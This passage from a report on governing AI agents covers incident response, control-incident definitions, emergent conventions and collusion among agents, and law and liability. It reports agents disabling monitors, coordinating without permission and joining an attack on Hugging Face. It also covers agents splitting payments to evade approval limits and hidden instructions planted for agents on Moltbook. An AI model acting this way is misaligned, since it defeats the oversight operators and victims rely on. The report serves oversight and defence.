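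The insurer can correct its own records, but once an effect reaches somebody else, it needs that person's cooperation:

| What the agents did | What the insurer can do | What may be impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled a payment that hasn't left | Cancel it | Nothing except the delay |
| Paid the wrong person | Ask the bank to recover the money, and pay the right person | The recipient has spent it |
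| Emailed a medical report to a stranger | Ask the stranger to delete it | The stranger has read or copied it |
| Told a policyholder that her claim had failed | Apologise and reopen the claim | She has already sold her car to pay for repairs |

The insurer should contain the incident before it corrects the payments. It should call the bank within minutes, before anyone has a complete list of the payments, because the bank may be able to hold money that the recipients haven't yet withdrawn.

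Restoring the database to its state at nine o'clock would remove the agents' errors, but it would also erase genuine changes customers had made since then. Staff instead need the audit trail to find each faulty entry and correct it separately. They should test the corrections on a few claims by hand, because a faulty automated correction could cause a second incident as quickly as the first.

### Notifying people and deciding when to resume

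The first notice to policyholders should tell them what happened to their money or data, whether it is still happening, and what they can do. It doesn't need to explain the cause. The insurer also has to tell the bank, its model provider and any regulator the law specifies. The agencies recommend sharing timelines and transcripts with the staff handling the incident at organisations whose systems an agent has affected.

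Each day the agents are idle adds 5,000 claims to the backlog, so managers will be under pressure to restart early. According to the National Law Review, the agencies advise operators to rebuild agents from verified copies of their software and to confirm that monitors, logs, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms work. Operators should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. The insurer, for example, could send Monday's faulty payment requests through an isolated copy of the system and see whether it blocks them. Someone then has to record the decision to resume and the remaining risk.

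A gradual restart would give further protection. If four agents restarted first, they would take about 125 actions in an hour, which six reviewers could read in about 42 minutes. This review would reveal a fault that affects every claim, but by the rule for random checks, 125 clean actions would show only that the fault rate is probably below 2.4%.

### The ten voluntary practices

The agencies group their ten practices into five stages. The examples in the last column come from accounts by the National Law Review and The Vanguard USA.

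| Stage | Practice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls | Give agents only the access they need, and expect them to find mistakes in the controls |
| | 2. Prepare staff and the organisation | Hold drills, and assess the risks before a training run or test |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Place "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent reaches them |
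| | 4. Test and protect the monitors | Keep agents away from monitoring software and its logs |
| Respond | 5. Preserve and analyse evidence | Have people check the main facts, and cross-check with models from another family |
| | 6. Shut down undesired activity | Stop the affected agents automatically and pause similar ones |
| Recover | 7. Verify containment before resuming | Make sure that every layer of control works |
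| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Tell those whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not its final target |
| | 9. Notify the government | Meet legal duties, then volunteer details of incidents and near-misses |
| | 10. Inform the public | Share details where appropriate, as early as feasible |

Unlike the insurer, a developer may have to handle an incident while a model is still in training, when the response may affect what the model learns. The agencies therefore recommend "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the behaviour behind the incident nor makes similar behaviour harder to detect later.

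A deployer that rents its model cannot follow some of the advice, such as preserving the model's weights. The NSA recommends the *Careful adoption* guidance to organisations that use agents.

### What counts as a control incident

The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that undermine limits set by their operator. The limits may be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the task or ensure human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. A near-miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

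Monday's payments would probably not count as a control incident, because the agents were following the insurer's own faulty software. A payment that an agent made because a thief had hidden an instruction in an invoice would not count either. But if an agent switched off its monitor to finish its claims sooner, without being told to, that would be a control incident. If a permission check had blocked the attempt, it might count as a near-miss.

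The distinction helps developers, who need to know whether a model departed from its instructions by itself, but it is less useful during an emergency. The BeyondTrust article objects that investigators rarely know an agent's intention when an incident begins, but they do have its identity, its permissions and a record of its actions. The insurer should therefore take the same first steps in all these cases and classify the incident later.

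How often control incidents happen depends heavily on the conditions. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 test runs. In one run, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, but the maintainer refused it. The institute, which published its findings on 4 August, found no resulting harm. It had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so the 8% rate is weak evidence about ordinary products. By contrast, one laboratory cited in the BeyondTrust article disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500.

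NIST may write separate guidance for ordinary malfunctions like the insurer's. MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering a two-part update of its general incident guide. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

### Victims outside the laboratory

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the practices for neglecting the people and organisations that agents harm. The eighth practice does concern affected parties, so the agencies didn't forget them. But it is written for the operator and gives victims no guidance on how to recognise an agent's activity, which records to keep or how to find someone who can stop it. It also focuses on compromised systems, so it may not protect someone an agent has falsely accused.

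The choice of advisers may have contributed to this. ExecutiveGov reports that feedback on the practices came from a NIST task group on agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment. MeriTalk describes that group as a forum for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents. Such organisations are more likely to cause a control incident than to suffer one.

Outsiders also suffer, in different ways, when an operator is slow to discover an incident or slow to tell them about it. If the insurer took 12 weeks to discover a fault, its agents could take six million actions first. If it discovered the fault in 15 minutes and told nobody for 12 weeks, the agents would do no further damage, but customers wouldn't know to watch for fraud. A victim that keeps ordinary logs for only the 90 days that IBM advises may also have deleted the evidence if it learns of a breach after four months.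 Incident reports should give separate dates for the first harmful action, its discovery and the first notice to victims.

Reports also need to be comparable, because a developer, a cloud company and a deployer may each see only part of the same failure. The Eurasia Review article calls for a common international format that covers the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes formal reports to a government body from the ongoing sharing of safety information among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Victims still need to be told in either case. A policyholder whose medical report went to a stranger on Monday morning should hear about it that day, even if the engineers don't find the cause until Thursday.

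## Telling whether agents are setting their own rules

A policyholder who receives a stranger's medical report will probably complain, but nobody may complain about a habit. Suppose the insurer discovers that its payment agents have stopped opening invoices and accept whatever sum the claims agents give them. No manager chose this. People might say that the agents are setting their own rules, but that could mean three different things:

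| What happened | What it looks like at the insurer | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| A convention arose from repeated interaction | No instruction covers the matter, and agents that work together skip the invoice | New copies of the same agents, with no shared history, still open it |
| Agents adopted a practice against instructions | The insurer told them to open every invoice, and they don't | The instruction, a record of the breach, and no person or attacker who directed it |
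| People stopped deciding | The instructions leave the matter open, and no manager has looked at how agents handle it | Nobody can say who chose the practice or when anyone last reviewed it |

More than one of these can be true at once. A shared habit doesn't prove any of them, because the insurer's 400 agents run on the same model, and if that model tends to skip invoices, they all would.

### How 24 agents settled on a name

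The best-known experiment on conventions among agents is by Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which the journal *Science Advances* published in 2025. They used the naming game, which researchers had already tried with people:

1. A program picks two of 24 agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses a name from a list of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. The program shuffles the list every time.
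3. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. The program picks another pair. Each agent's prompt includes the choices and scores from its last five games.

The prompt describes a game with one other player and doesn't mention a group or offer a reward for group-wide agreement. Even so, with three of the four language models tested, the whole group was using a single name by about the fifteenth round. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

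When the list contained the whole alphabet, groups always settled on "A" because individual agents already preferred it. With only two letters, Q and M, groups of Llama 3.1 agents favoured M, even though agents with no history chose it 50.8% of the time, which is no different from chance. A test of agents without any history would therefore have missed the groups' bias, which came from how agents responded to failure. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, chose M next in 85% of cases. An agent that had played Q and then M, and failed both times, chose Q next in only 45%.

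Flint Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents, which always used the name that the group had not adopted. Once there were enough of them, the whole group switched to that name. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and the name. In a similar experiment with people, it was about 25%.

### Did the agents negotiate or start out alike?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected that the models' training data may have included descriptions of such experiments. They showed the rules to 14 models and asked whether the set-up resembled any known theory. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. The groups might therefore have been reproducing a published result.

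Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, pointed out that every model they asked described a game between two players, not a group. If each agent had stuck with its first successful name, the group would have ended up with several names. A memorised script also doesn't explain why a committed minority could overturn an agreement, since the textbook advice would be to keep the established name. This last argument is the most convincing because it rests on the agents' behaviour rather than on models' self-reports.

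An independent test supports both sides in part. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the game with 12 small open-weight models, and ten formed conventions. In five of those ten, the first 20 pairs all matched on the first name in the list, so the agents had nothing to negotiate. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent the list in a different order, those five models needed 75 to 129 interactions to agree instead of 50, but they still settled on the same name. The agents did negotiate, but a preference they already shared largely determined the outcome.

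Committed minorities also had less predictable effects in this test. Two models switched when 20% of the agents were committed, five needed 30% or more, and two didn't switch at any level tested. Small details of the set-up mattered too. One model's groups stopped forming conventions when the agents' character descriptions were given as a table instead of a sentence. The insurer therefore can't take a safe percentage from these experiments and apply it to its own agents.

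### Larger groups and well-connected agents

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how often a model chose each word after each possible history, then used those frequencies to simulate larger groups. When the choice was between "her" and "his", individual agents from four models had nearly identical tendencies, but groups based on two of the models settled on "her" and groups based on the other two settled on "his". If the insurer changes its model, the group's habits might therefore change without a test of single agents showing any difference. Larger groups were also more predictable. Above a certain size, which varied from two agents to about 10,000, a group that reached agreement always chose the same word.

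In those simulations, any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) instead gave each of 10,000 simulated agents a fixed set of partners, with a few agents having far more partners than the rest. When the best-connected agents were committed to an alternative convention, it typically replaced the existing one once they made up 3% of the population. The share needed was 16% when the committed agents were placed at random and 35% when they were the least connected.

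For 400 agents, 3% is 12 and 16% is 64, though nobody has measured this for agents that handle claims. The simulated agents only had to choose between two words and gained by matching, and the models behind them are much less capable than today's. But the insurer's agents also have some reason to match. If a payment agent rejects a request, the claims agent may send the next one in a form that worked before. The payment agent that serves every department deals with the most other agents, so the insurer should examine that agent's habits first.

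The copies that handle the insurer's claims last only minutes, so a convention can persist only if later copies read something that earlier ones left behind, such as case notes, a shared template or old messages. The insurer can inspect all of these.

### Prices that nobody agreed on

Agents that settle on a shared price can do harm, unlike agents that settle on a shared name. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reviews an experiment by Fish and co-authors in which language models set prices for competing sellers. Prices rose above the competitive level although nobody had told the agents to collude, and small changes in the prompt altered how far they rose. When the researchers inserted concerns about a price war into an agent's written reasoning, its prices went up, so this text seems to have influenced its behaviour.

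*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairs of similar, patient agents kept prices high. Some differences between the agents weakened this effect, but using models of different sizes did not, because the smaller model tended to follow the larger one's price. Encouragingly, a simple instruction to avoid collusion brought prices down almost to cost, though someone has to realise that the instruction is needed.

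*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also cites evidence from a real market, a study of German petrol stations. It found that margins rose when both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. The study covered pricing software in general, so it doesn't show that language models have the same effect. Most experiments involve only two sellers, and collusion is harder to sustain with more. Insurance customers usually have more than two companies to choose from, which should offer some protection.

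### Moltbook

Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents, seemed to show agents developing a society of their own outside the laboratory, and Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". It opened on 28 January 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within three days, according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a Tsinghua University study. Agents' accounts discussed their own consciousness, announced a religion called Crustafarianism, declared humanity obsolete and appeared to invent a private language.

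Moltbook's count of 1.5 million agents was misleading. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind those agents. Gal Nagli, a security researcher, said he had used a single agent to register 500,000 accounts. A security flaw also let people post as any agent.

Li tried to separate human-driven accounts from autonomous ones by how regularly they posted. Agents on Moltbook mostly ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. A person can prompt an agent at any time, which breaks the regular pattern. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4.5 and 3.5 hours give about 0.1. Gaps of 0.1, 0.4 and 11.5 hours have the same average but give about 1.3. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous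 posting and values above 1 as a sign of human prompting.

Of the 22,020 accounts in the data, 7,807 had posted often enough to classify. Of these, 26.5% were regular, 36.8% irregular and 36.7% in between. Li also traced six popular themes to the first account that posted about each. Three of those accounts were irregular, one was in between, and two had posted too little to classify.

None of the six themes began with a clearly autonomous account, but three out of six is weak support for Li's conclusion that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven". Li had no accounts whose true status was known, so the method's error rate is unknown. Li's main check used a shutdown that forced owners to reconnect their agents. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% were irregular. But the shutdown itself could make a regular account look irregular. It lasted about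 68 hours by the times Li gives, and an agent with ten four-hour gaps and one 68-hour gap would score about 1.9. Unless Li excluded that gap, the check is much weaker than it appears.

Even a perfectly regular account may follow a script that a person wrote. Moltbook's instruction file suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. That may explain why 17.2% of posts before the shutdown used expressions such as "my human", which could pass for slang that the agents had developed. The insurer should search its prompts and templates for the source of a shared habit before calling it a convention.

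The agents also had little of the repeated interaction from which conventions arise. Almost 94% of comments were replies to a post rather than to another comment, and when one agent commented on another's post, the other commented in return only about 1% of the time. Four accounts, which Li believes one person controlled, wrote 32% of all comments.

Observers still disagree about how to interpret the remaining activity. Simon Willison said the agents were acting out science fiction from their training data, though he also saw evidence that agents had become much more powerful. Passaro and colleagues cite work that treats Moltbook as a real network, in which agents form communities with a strong hierarchy. Role-play can still have real effects, because an agent that plays a rebel on a forum may have access to its owner's email. One analysis that Li cites found hidden instructions aimed at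 other agents in 2.6% of the content. Moltbook is therefore poor evidence that agents form societies, though it gives good reason to expect that people will connect agents to text from strangers before anyone has made this safe.

### Practices that agents adopt against instructions

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation communicated and coordinated without permission, and many of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The incident is much stronger evidence than Moltbook because the agents had clear limits and outside investigators could read records of their actions.

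The records don't support the idea that the agents wanted to escape or were hostile towards people. The reason the agents gave most often was to learn how the test's scoring worked, though their stated reasons are weak evidence. The incident also took place in a security test, where the agents' task was to break into computer systems. An overseer can establish that agents crossed a limit, and guard against it happening again, without determining their motives.

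Suppose the insurer finds 60 claims in a month that its agents paid in two parts, each just under the $10,000 at which a person must approve a payment. The agents may be avoiding approval, but it is also possible that roofers bill in two stages, a claims manager put the idea in a template, or a thief hid an instruction in the invoices. After ruling out these other causes, the insurer could run 100 large claims through an isolated copy of the system, first with the $10,000 limit and then with a $20,000 limit. If the agents split 30 payments at just under $10,000 in the first run and none in the second, the limit is causing the splits. That would be another reason to apply the limit to the total paid on each claim.

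### When people stop deciding

Agents can also end up making the rules while obeying every instruction. Rohde argues that a chief executive's authority may become nominal because a general instruction leaves many small decisions open.

For example, the head of claims might tell the agents to deduct a fair amount for wear when they pay for an old roof, without saying how much. The agents deduct 20% from every roof more than ten years old, and they do it consistently because they all run on the same model. If the insurer pays 50 such claims a day, averaging $8,000 before the deduction, the deduction reduces payments to policyholders by $80,000 a day. The 20% is now the company's policy, although nobody at the company chose it. The head of claims could change it in an afternoon, so this is not the loss of control that some forecasters warn about, but she would first have to find out that the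 policy exists.

Random checks may not help a reviewer notice that agents have set their own rule. She looks for mistakes, and a 20% deduction for an old roof is a reasonable decision, so she approves it each time. With 400 human clerks, some would have deducted 10% and others 30%, and complaints about the difference would probably have reached a manager. Agents that all make the same choice are less likely to cause such complaints.

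The head of claims can delegate such decisions and still be in charge, as long as she can find out how the agents use their discretion and change it. She could ask for a monthly list of the questions her instructions left open, how the agents answered each one and how much money was involved. The deduction becomes her rule if she sets it at 15% or decides to keep it at 20%, but her authority is still nominal if she signs the list every month without reading it.

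### Signs to watch for

An overseer at the insurer could watch for these signs:

- Payments bunch just below an approval limit, or agents keep trying other routes after a refusal.
- Agents exchange messages or files through a channel that nobody set up, or use abbreviations that staff can't explain.
- A new habit appears first among the agents that deal with one well-connected agent, and then spreads.
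- Premiums rise and fall with a competitor's when the insurer's own costs haven't changed.
- The agents' behaviour has changed since last year, but their written instructions haven't.
- The agents' owner can't say who chose a practice, or managers accept every rule change that the system proposes.

Each sign can have an innocent explanation, so the overseer needs a way to check. For the unopened invoices, she could give the same 100 claims to the working agents and to new copies that can't read the shared notes. If the working agents skip 60 invoices and the new copies skip five, something in the notes is keeping the habit going. The insurer can delete the notes and see whether the habit returns. If both groups skip about 60, the cause is more likely to be the model or its instructions, and deleting the notes won't help. She should repeat the test with groups of new copies that work together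 for a week, because a habit that depends on interaction won't appear in an agent working alone.

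## Making the duties binding through law, standards and liability

Nothing described so far would require the insurer to look for such habits. The Illinois audit law binds large developers, and most of the official advice on identity, records and incidents is voluntary. To require more, a government can write rules for agents, enforce general duties companies already have, or make companies pay for the harm their agents do.

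### Six regimes compared

| Regime | Who it addresses | What it asks for | Can anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Organisations that deploy agents | Limits on each agent, a responsible person, approval checkpoints, testing | No, it has been voluntary since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Developers and deployers of systems with certain uses | Risk management, records, human oversight | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
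| US federal guidance | Developers and deployers | NIST's identity tenets and the agencies' incident practices | No, both have been voluntary since October 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most capable models | Published safety plans, reports of serious incidents | Yes, from January 2027 |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in China | Control of content, security assessments for some services | Yes, since August 2023 |
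| UK good-practice paper for financial firms | Regulated firms that use AI | Clear accountability, human oversight, tested outcomes | Not the paper, but the rules behind it |

Singapore has the most specific advice on agents. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's technology and media regulator, IMDA, is for companies that build or buy agents. IMDA recommends tying each agent's identity to a supervising agent, a person or a department. It also suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond, which could reveal reviewers who approve everything within seconds. The framework, launched on 22 January 2026, is nonbinding, as K&L Gates Straits Law (2026) notes in *Singapore's New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

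One of IMDA's case studies comes from Dayos, an automation company that sorted its internal IT requests by risk. An agent handles the 60% that are easy to reverse, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent finds the problem but an engineer has to approve the repair. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study shows that a company can follow IMDA's advice, but it gives no error rate, so it doesn't establish whether the advice works.

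Singapore's government was considering stronger protections for high-risk uses in October 2026, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). On 4 November a member of parliament proposed a national registry of agents. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that the minister, Jasmin Lau, supported the aim but wanted to build on industry standards before deciding whether a registry was needed. Singapore's financial regulator is developing a system to verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through. The system would stop the insurer's $8,400 from reaching account 742 only if the agent's authority named the right account.

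The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its main duties for AI systems have not yet taken effect. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of the duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas. The list includes pricing health insurance for individuals but not paying claims for damaged roofs, so these duties probably would not apply to the insurer's claims agents.

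The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products to 2 August 2028. Separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as the one the insurer rents, have applied since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice explains how these developers can comply. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the code requires extensive measures against misuse, although the Act itself contains little on the subject.

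New York's and China's laws would affect the insurer even less. The RAISE Act binds the developers of frontier models, so a company that rents one has no duties under it. China's 2023 measures cover services offered to the public and exempt companies that use generative AI only internally. Under these measures, an insurer in China would therefore have duties for an agent that talks to customers, but perhaps none for one that sorts claims.

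### What the UK's financial regulator expects

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) relies on duties that financial firms already have. On 19 October 2026 it published 20 short case studies of good and poor practice in the use of AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) says the case studies create no new requirements. But a British insurer would be unwise to ignore them, because the FCA can already enforce the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm. A firm that repeats a published example of poor practice will struggle to argue that the resulting harm was unforeseeable.

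National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* shows that firms don't automatically fulfil their existing duties. It reports that the FCA found firms that had deployed AI before deciding how to govern it. When risks emerged, nobody had a clear way to raise them, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability.

The FCA told a parliamentary committee in October that it wasn't yet asking for new powers. It is applying its existing powers more broadly. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA's rules on major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. If the insurer's permission checks blocked a $90,000 payment to a thief, the insurer might have to report the attempt even though no money had left. In a survey by the FCA and the Bank of England, described in the same article, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed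 agents, mostly to help people make decisions.

On 24 November, after Meta announced the British launch of its personal agent, Muse, the FCA addressed technology companies. CNA's *AI agents could trigger financial regulation for tech firms, UK watchdog says* reports that calling a business a technology provider doesn't exempt it from financial regulation if its agent gives regulated advice or makes payments. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* adds that a regulated firm remains responsible when it buys its AI from someone else. The FCA also asked firms to consider whether they should accept payments that a customer's agent instructs, and what they might owe if the customer later objects.

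UK regulators plan more specific rules. The FCA plans a framework for agents in finance that covers identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The UK's data protection regulator expects to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027, its executive director William Malcolm writes in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (2026).

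### Where the laws fit agents badly

Suppose account 742 got into the roof claim because a supplier had changed how its invoice-reading tool fills in a missing account number. One company trained the model, another built the agent, a third supplied the tool, and the insurer deployed the agent. The AI Act gives each party duties according to its role, and relies on each to give the next the information it needs. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a problem of many hands, and argue that agents make the existing gaps in information worse. The model's developer may not know that its model pays claims, and the insurer can't see what the tool's supplier changed last week.

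Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes a report by four UK regulators, which also found that responsibility is harder to establish when several agents are involved. IMDA recommends that the deployer set out each party's obligations by contract and demand logs of tool calls. IMDA also describes a blunter approach used by the drug company MSD, which by default confines suppliers' agents to the suppliers' own software. Under that rule, the insurer's invoice tool could read invoices but couldn't send anything to the payment system.

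Laws for fixed products also assume that a regulator can judge a product when it goes on sale, but an update can change an agent's legal category. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) describes an assistant that explains a household's spending and later starts to recommend loans. Its overall purpose may be the same, but its provider may now need authorisation as a credit broker. Under the AI Act, a company that gives a system a new high-risk purpose can take on the developer's duties. The insurer could take on these duties if a manager asked the claims agent to price health policies.

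The British response to Muse shows one way to handle this. Meta amended its consumer terms after talks with the competition regulator, and agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting to the data protection regulator as the product develops. Regulators could therefore learn about a new tool soon after Meta adds it. They can't monitor every company that connects an agent to its email this closely, so most deployers will have to reassess their own agents. Legal 500 recommends contracts that define what an agent may do at first and require the customer's approval for certain changes.

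The law is also hard to enforce across borders. The AI Act covers AI systems whose output is used in the EU, wherever the company is based. An insurer in Singapore that uses an agent to price health cover for someone in Spain may therefore have duties under the Act. But the model may run in Ireland and the records may be in California, and a Spanish regulator can't simply go and inspect them. Even within the EU, the Act divides enforcement between national authorities and the European Commission's AI Office. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that agents complicate this division and could delay intervention.

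### One wrong payment under four kinds of liability

Liability law determines who pays for the harm an agent causes, and leaves the company to decide how to run the agent and find the cheapest way of preventing that harm. The law varies between countries, but the general principles are similar enough that the roof payment can illustrate them.

The insurer normally still owes the policyholder $8,400, because paying a stranger doesn't settle a debt to him. The remaining question is whether the insurer can recover the loss from anyone else.

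Under agency law, a company is responsible for what its agent does with actual or apparent authority. An AI agent isn't an agent in this legal sense, but a court can reach the same result by treating its actions as the insurer's own. The bank received a request with the insurer's genuine credential, so it could probably charge the insurer's account. The insurer could dismiss or perhaps sue a clerk who exceeded her authority, but it can't do either to the payment agent, so it bears the loss.

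Under product liability law, the producer of a defective product has to pay for certain kinds of harm, even if it was careful. A new EU directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. It covers death, injury, damaged property and some lost data, but not a purely financial loss such as the $8,400. US courts also tend to leave such losses to contracts. The insurer would have to rely on its contract with the tool's supplier, which may limit what the supplier owes. Product liability would be far more useful to someone injured by an agent that controls machinery.

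**Negligence.** Here the question is whether somebody failed to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a comparison. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Suppose 30 of the insurer's 5,000 daily claim payments go to the wrong account, and checking the account holder's name would stop 24 of them. P is then 24 ÷ 5,000, or 0.48%. If the average payment, L, is $2,000, P × L is $9.60. If the check costs 20 cents, B is far below $9.60, and leaving the check out looks negligent. Courts rarely have such precise numbers, and the insurer's would come from its own audit trail.

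The policyholder might sue for negligence to recover more than the payment itself, such as interest on a loan he needed while he waited. The insurer couldn't avoid liability by blaming the agent. In 2024, Air Canada suggested that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own actions after the chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate him.

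**Insurance.** The insurer could buy cover for its agents' mistakes. If it had to bear the first $10,000 of each loss, it would recover nothing for the roof payment, but it could recover $1.24 million of the $1.25 million that the faulty update sent out in an hour. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA recommends considering cyber insurance, and advises firms to find out whether they can get suitable cover at an affordable price. Firms should also read the policy closely, because cover against intruders may not include losses caused by an agent that had valid credentials and paid the wrong person.

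Insurers could charge less to cover agents that pay only verified accounts, which would give companies a reason to adopt this check before they lose money. But many companies run agents on the same few models, so a fault in one model could produce thousands of claims in the same week. This is much harder to insure than thousands of unrelated claims.

Liability can work without anyone predicting which tools agents will use in 2028. It works best when the loss is large, the victim notices it and the company can pay. Few customers would go to court over a wrongful $50 deduction, even if the agents had made it on every claim, but a regulator can act on the total loss. Liability is therefore a good supplement to rules for agents, but a poor substitute for them when each victim loses little or nobody could afford to repair the harm.

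### Agreements between countries

Governments have so far coordinated mainly through advice and meetings. *Careful adoption* is joint guidance from cyber-security agencies. In November 2026 the Global Privacy Assembly, a forum of data protection authorities, adopted a resolution on agents and privacy, which Malcolm's office co-sponsored. AsiaOne reports that Singapore plans to promote international standards and common testing tools for agents when it chairs ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, in 2027. The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. None of these measures lets a victim in one country stop an agent in another.

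Suppose someone abroad runs an agent that floods the insurer with forged claims. A useful agreement would have to settle:

- how the insurer's government can find out who is responsible for the agent, and which foreign identities it accepts;
- who can ask for the agent to be stopped, and how quickly the other country has to respond;
- which incidents governments report to each other;
- who has to preserve the logs and the model for foreign investigators;
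- which country's courts hear the insurer's claim.

Stopping the agent is the most urgent of these. Formal requests for evidence between countries often take months, and the agent could keep filing forged claims in the meantime. The United States and China could start modestly, with a contact point in each country staffed day and night. They could pass on warnings without revealing how their models work, but each would have to trust the other not to invent incidents as an excuse to shut down a competitor. A request to stop an agent should therefore come with evidence, such as signed records of the agent's actions.

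### The case for and against voluntary standards

Voluntary standards are quick to write and easy to correct. IMDA published the first version of its standard in January 2026 and revised it in May, after more than 60 companies had commented. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's first high-risk duties will apply in December 2027. A legislator writing detailed rules for agents in 2021 would have had to guess how agents would work.

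Companies also have their own reasons to follow a good standard. In one survey that Lewis Silkin cites, 60% of consumers said they would stop using an AI shopping agent after a single mistake. A voluntary standard can gain legal force indirectly if a customer writes it into a contract or a court treats it as evidence of what a careful company does.

The companies most likely to follow a voluntary standard are the ones that were already careful. An insurer that skips the checks saves money and pays claims faster than competitors that do them. Customers can punish only the mistakes they notice, and a policyholder who loses 20% of his roof payment to a rule that no manager chose may never find out. Industry also plays a large part in writing standards, even those that support a binding law. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this could weaken the AI Act's constraints on agents.

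The objections are strongest for duties that protect outsiders, and those should be binding. The insurer should have to name a person who answers for each agent, keep records that a court can use, report serious incidents and compensate the people its agents harm. These duties don't depend on which protocol or model is current, so a legislator could write them into law now with little risk that they will be obsolete in two years. Voluntary standards are better suited to details that depend on the technology, such as how to format a token or how many payments to sample. The FCA's approach comes closest to this division, but it covers only businesses that need the FCA's permission to operate. A shop or a landlord that gives an agent access to customers' accounts answers to other regulators, which may not be monitoring this.

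## Judging whether governance can be built in time

Most of the binding duties on AI agents take effect in 2027 or later, and companies are already using agents. Anyone who wants to judge whether that is too late can work through three steps:

1. Choose a few indicators of how organisations use agents, and a few of how well they govern them.
2. Measure them repeatedly and compare how fast they change.
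3. Name the point after which people would struggle to regain control, and estimate whether governance will be working before then.

The second step is easy to get wrong, because a rising percentage can hide a growing problem. Here is an invented example from the insurance industry:

| Year | Insurers whose agents can pay claims | Of these, able to stop an agent within a minute | Share | Unable to |
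|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 100 |
| 2027 | 400 | 240 | 60% | 160 |
| 2028 | 600 | 420 | 70% | 180 |

A survey would show the share of insurers with a quick way to stop their agents rising steadily from 50% to 70%, even though the number without one would have risen by 80%.

### How fast agents are improving and spreading

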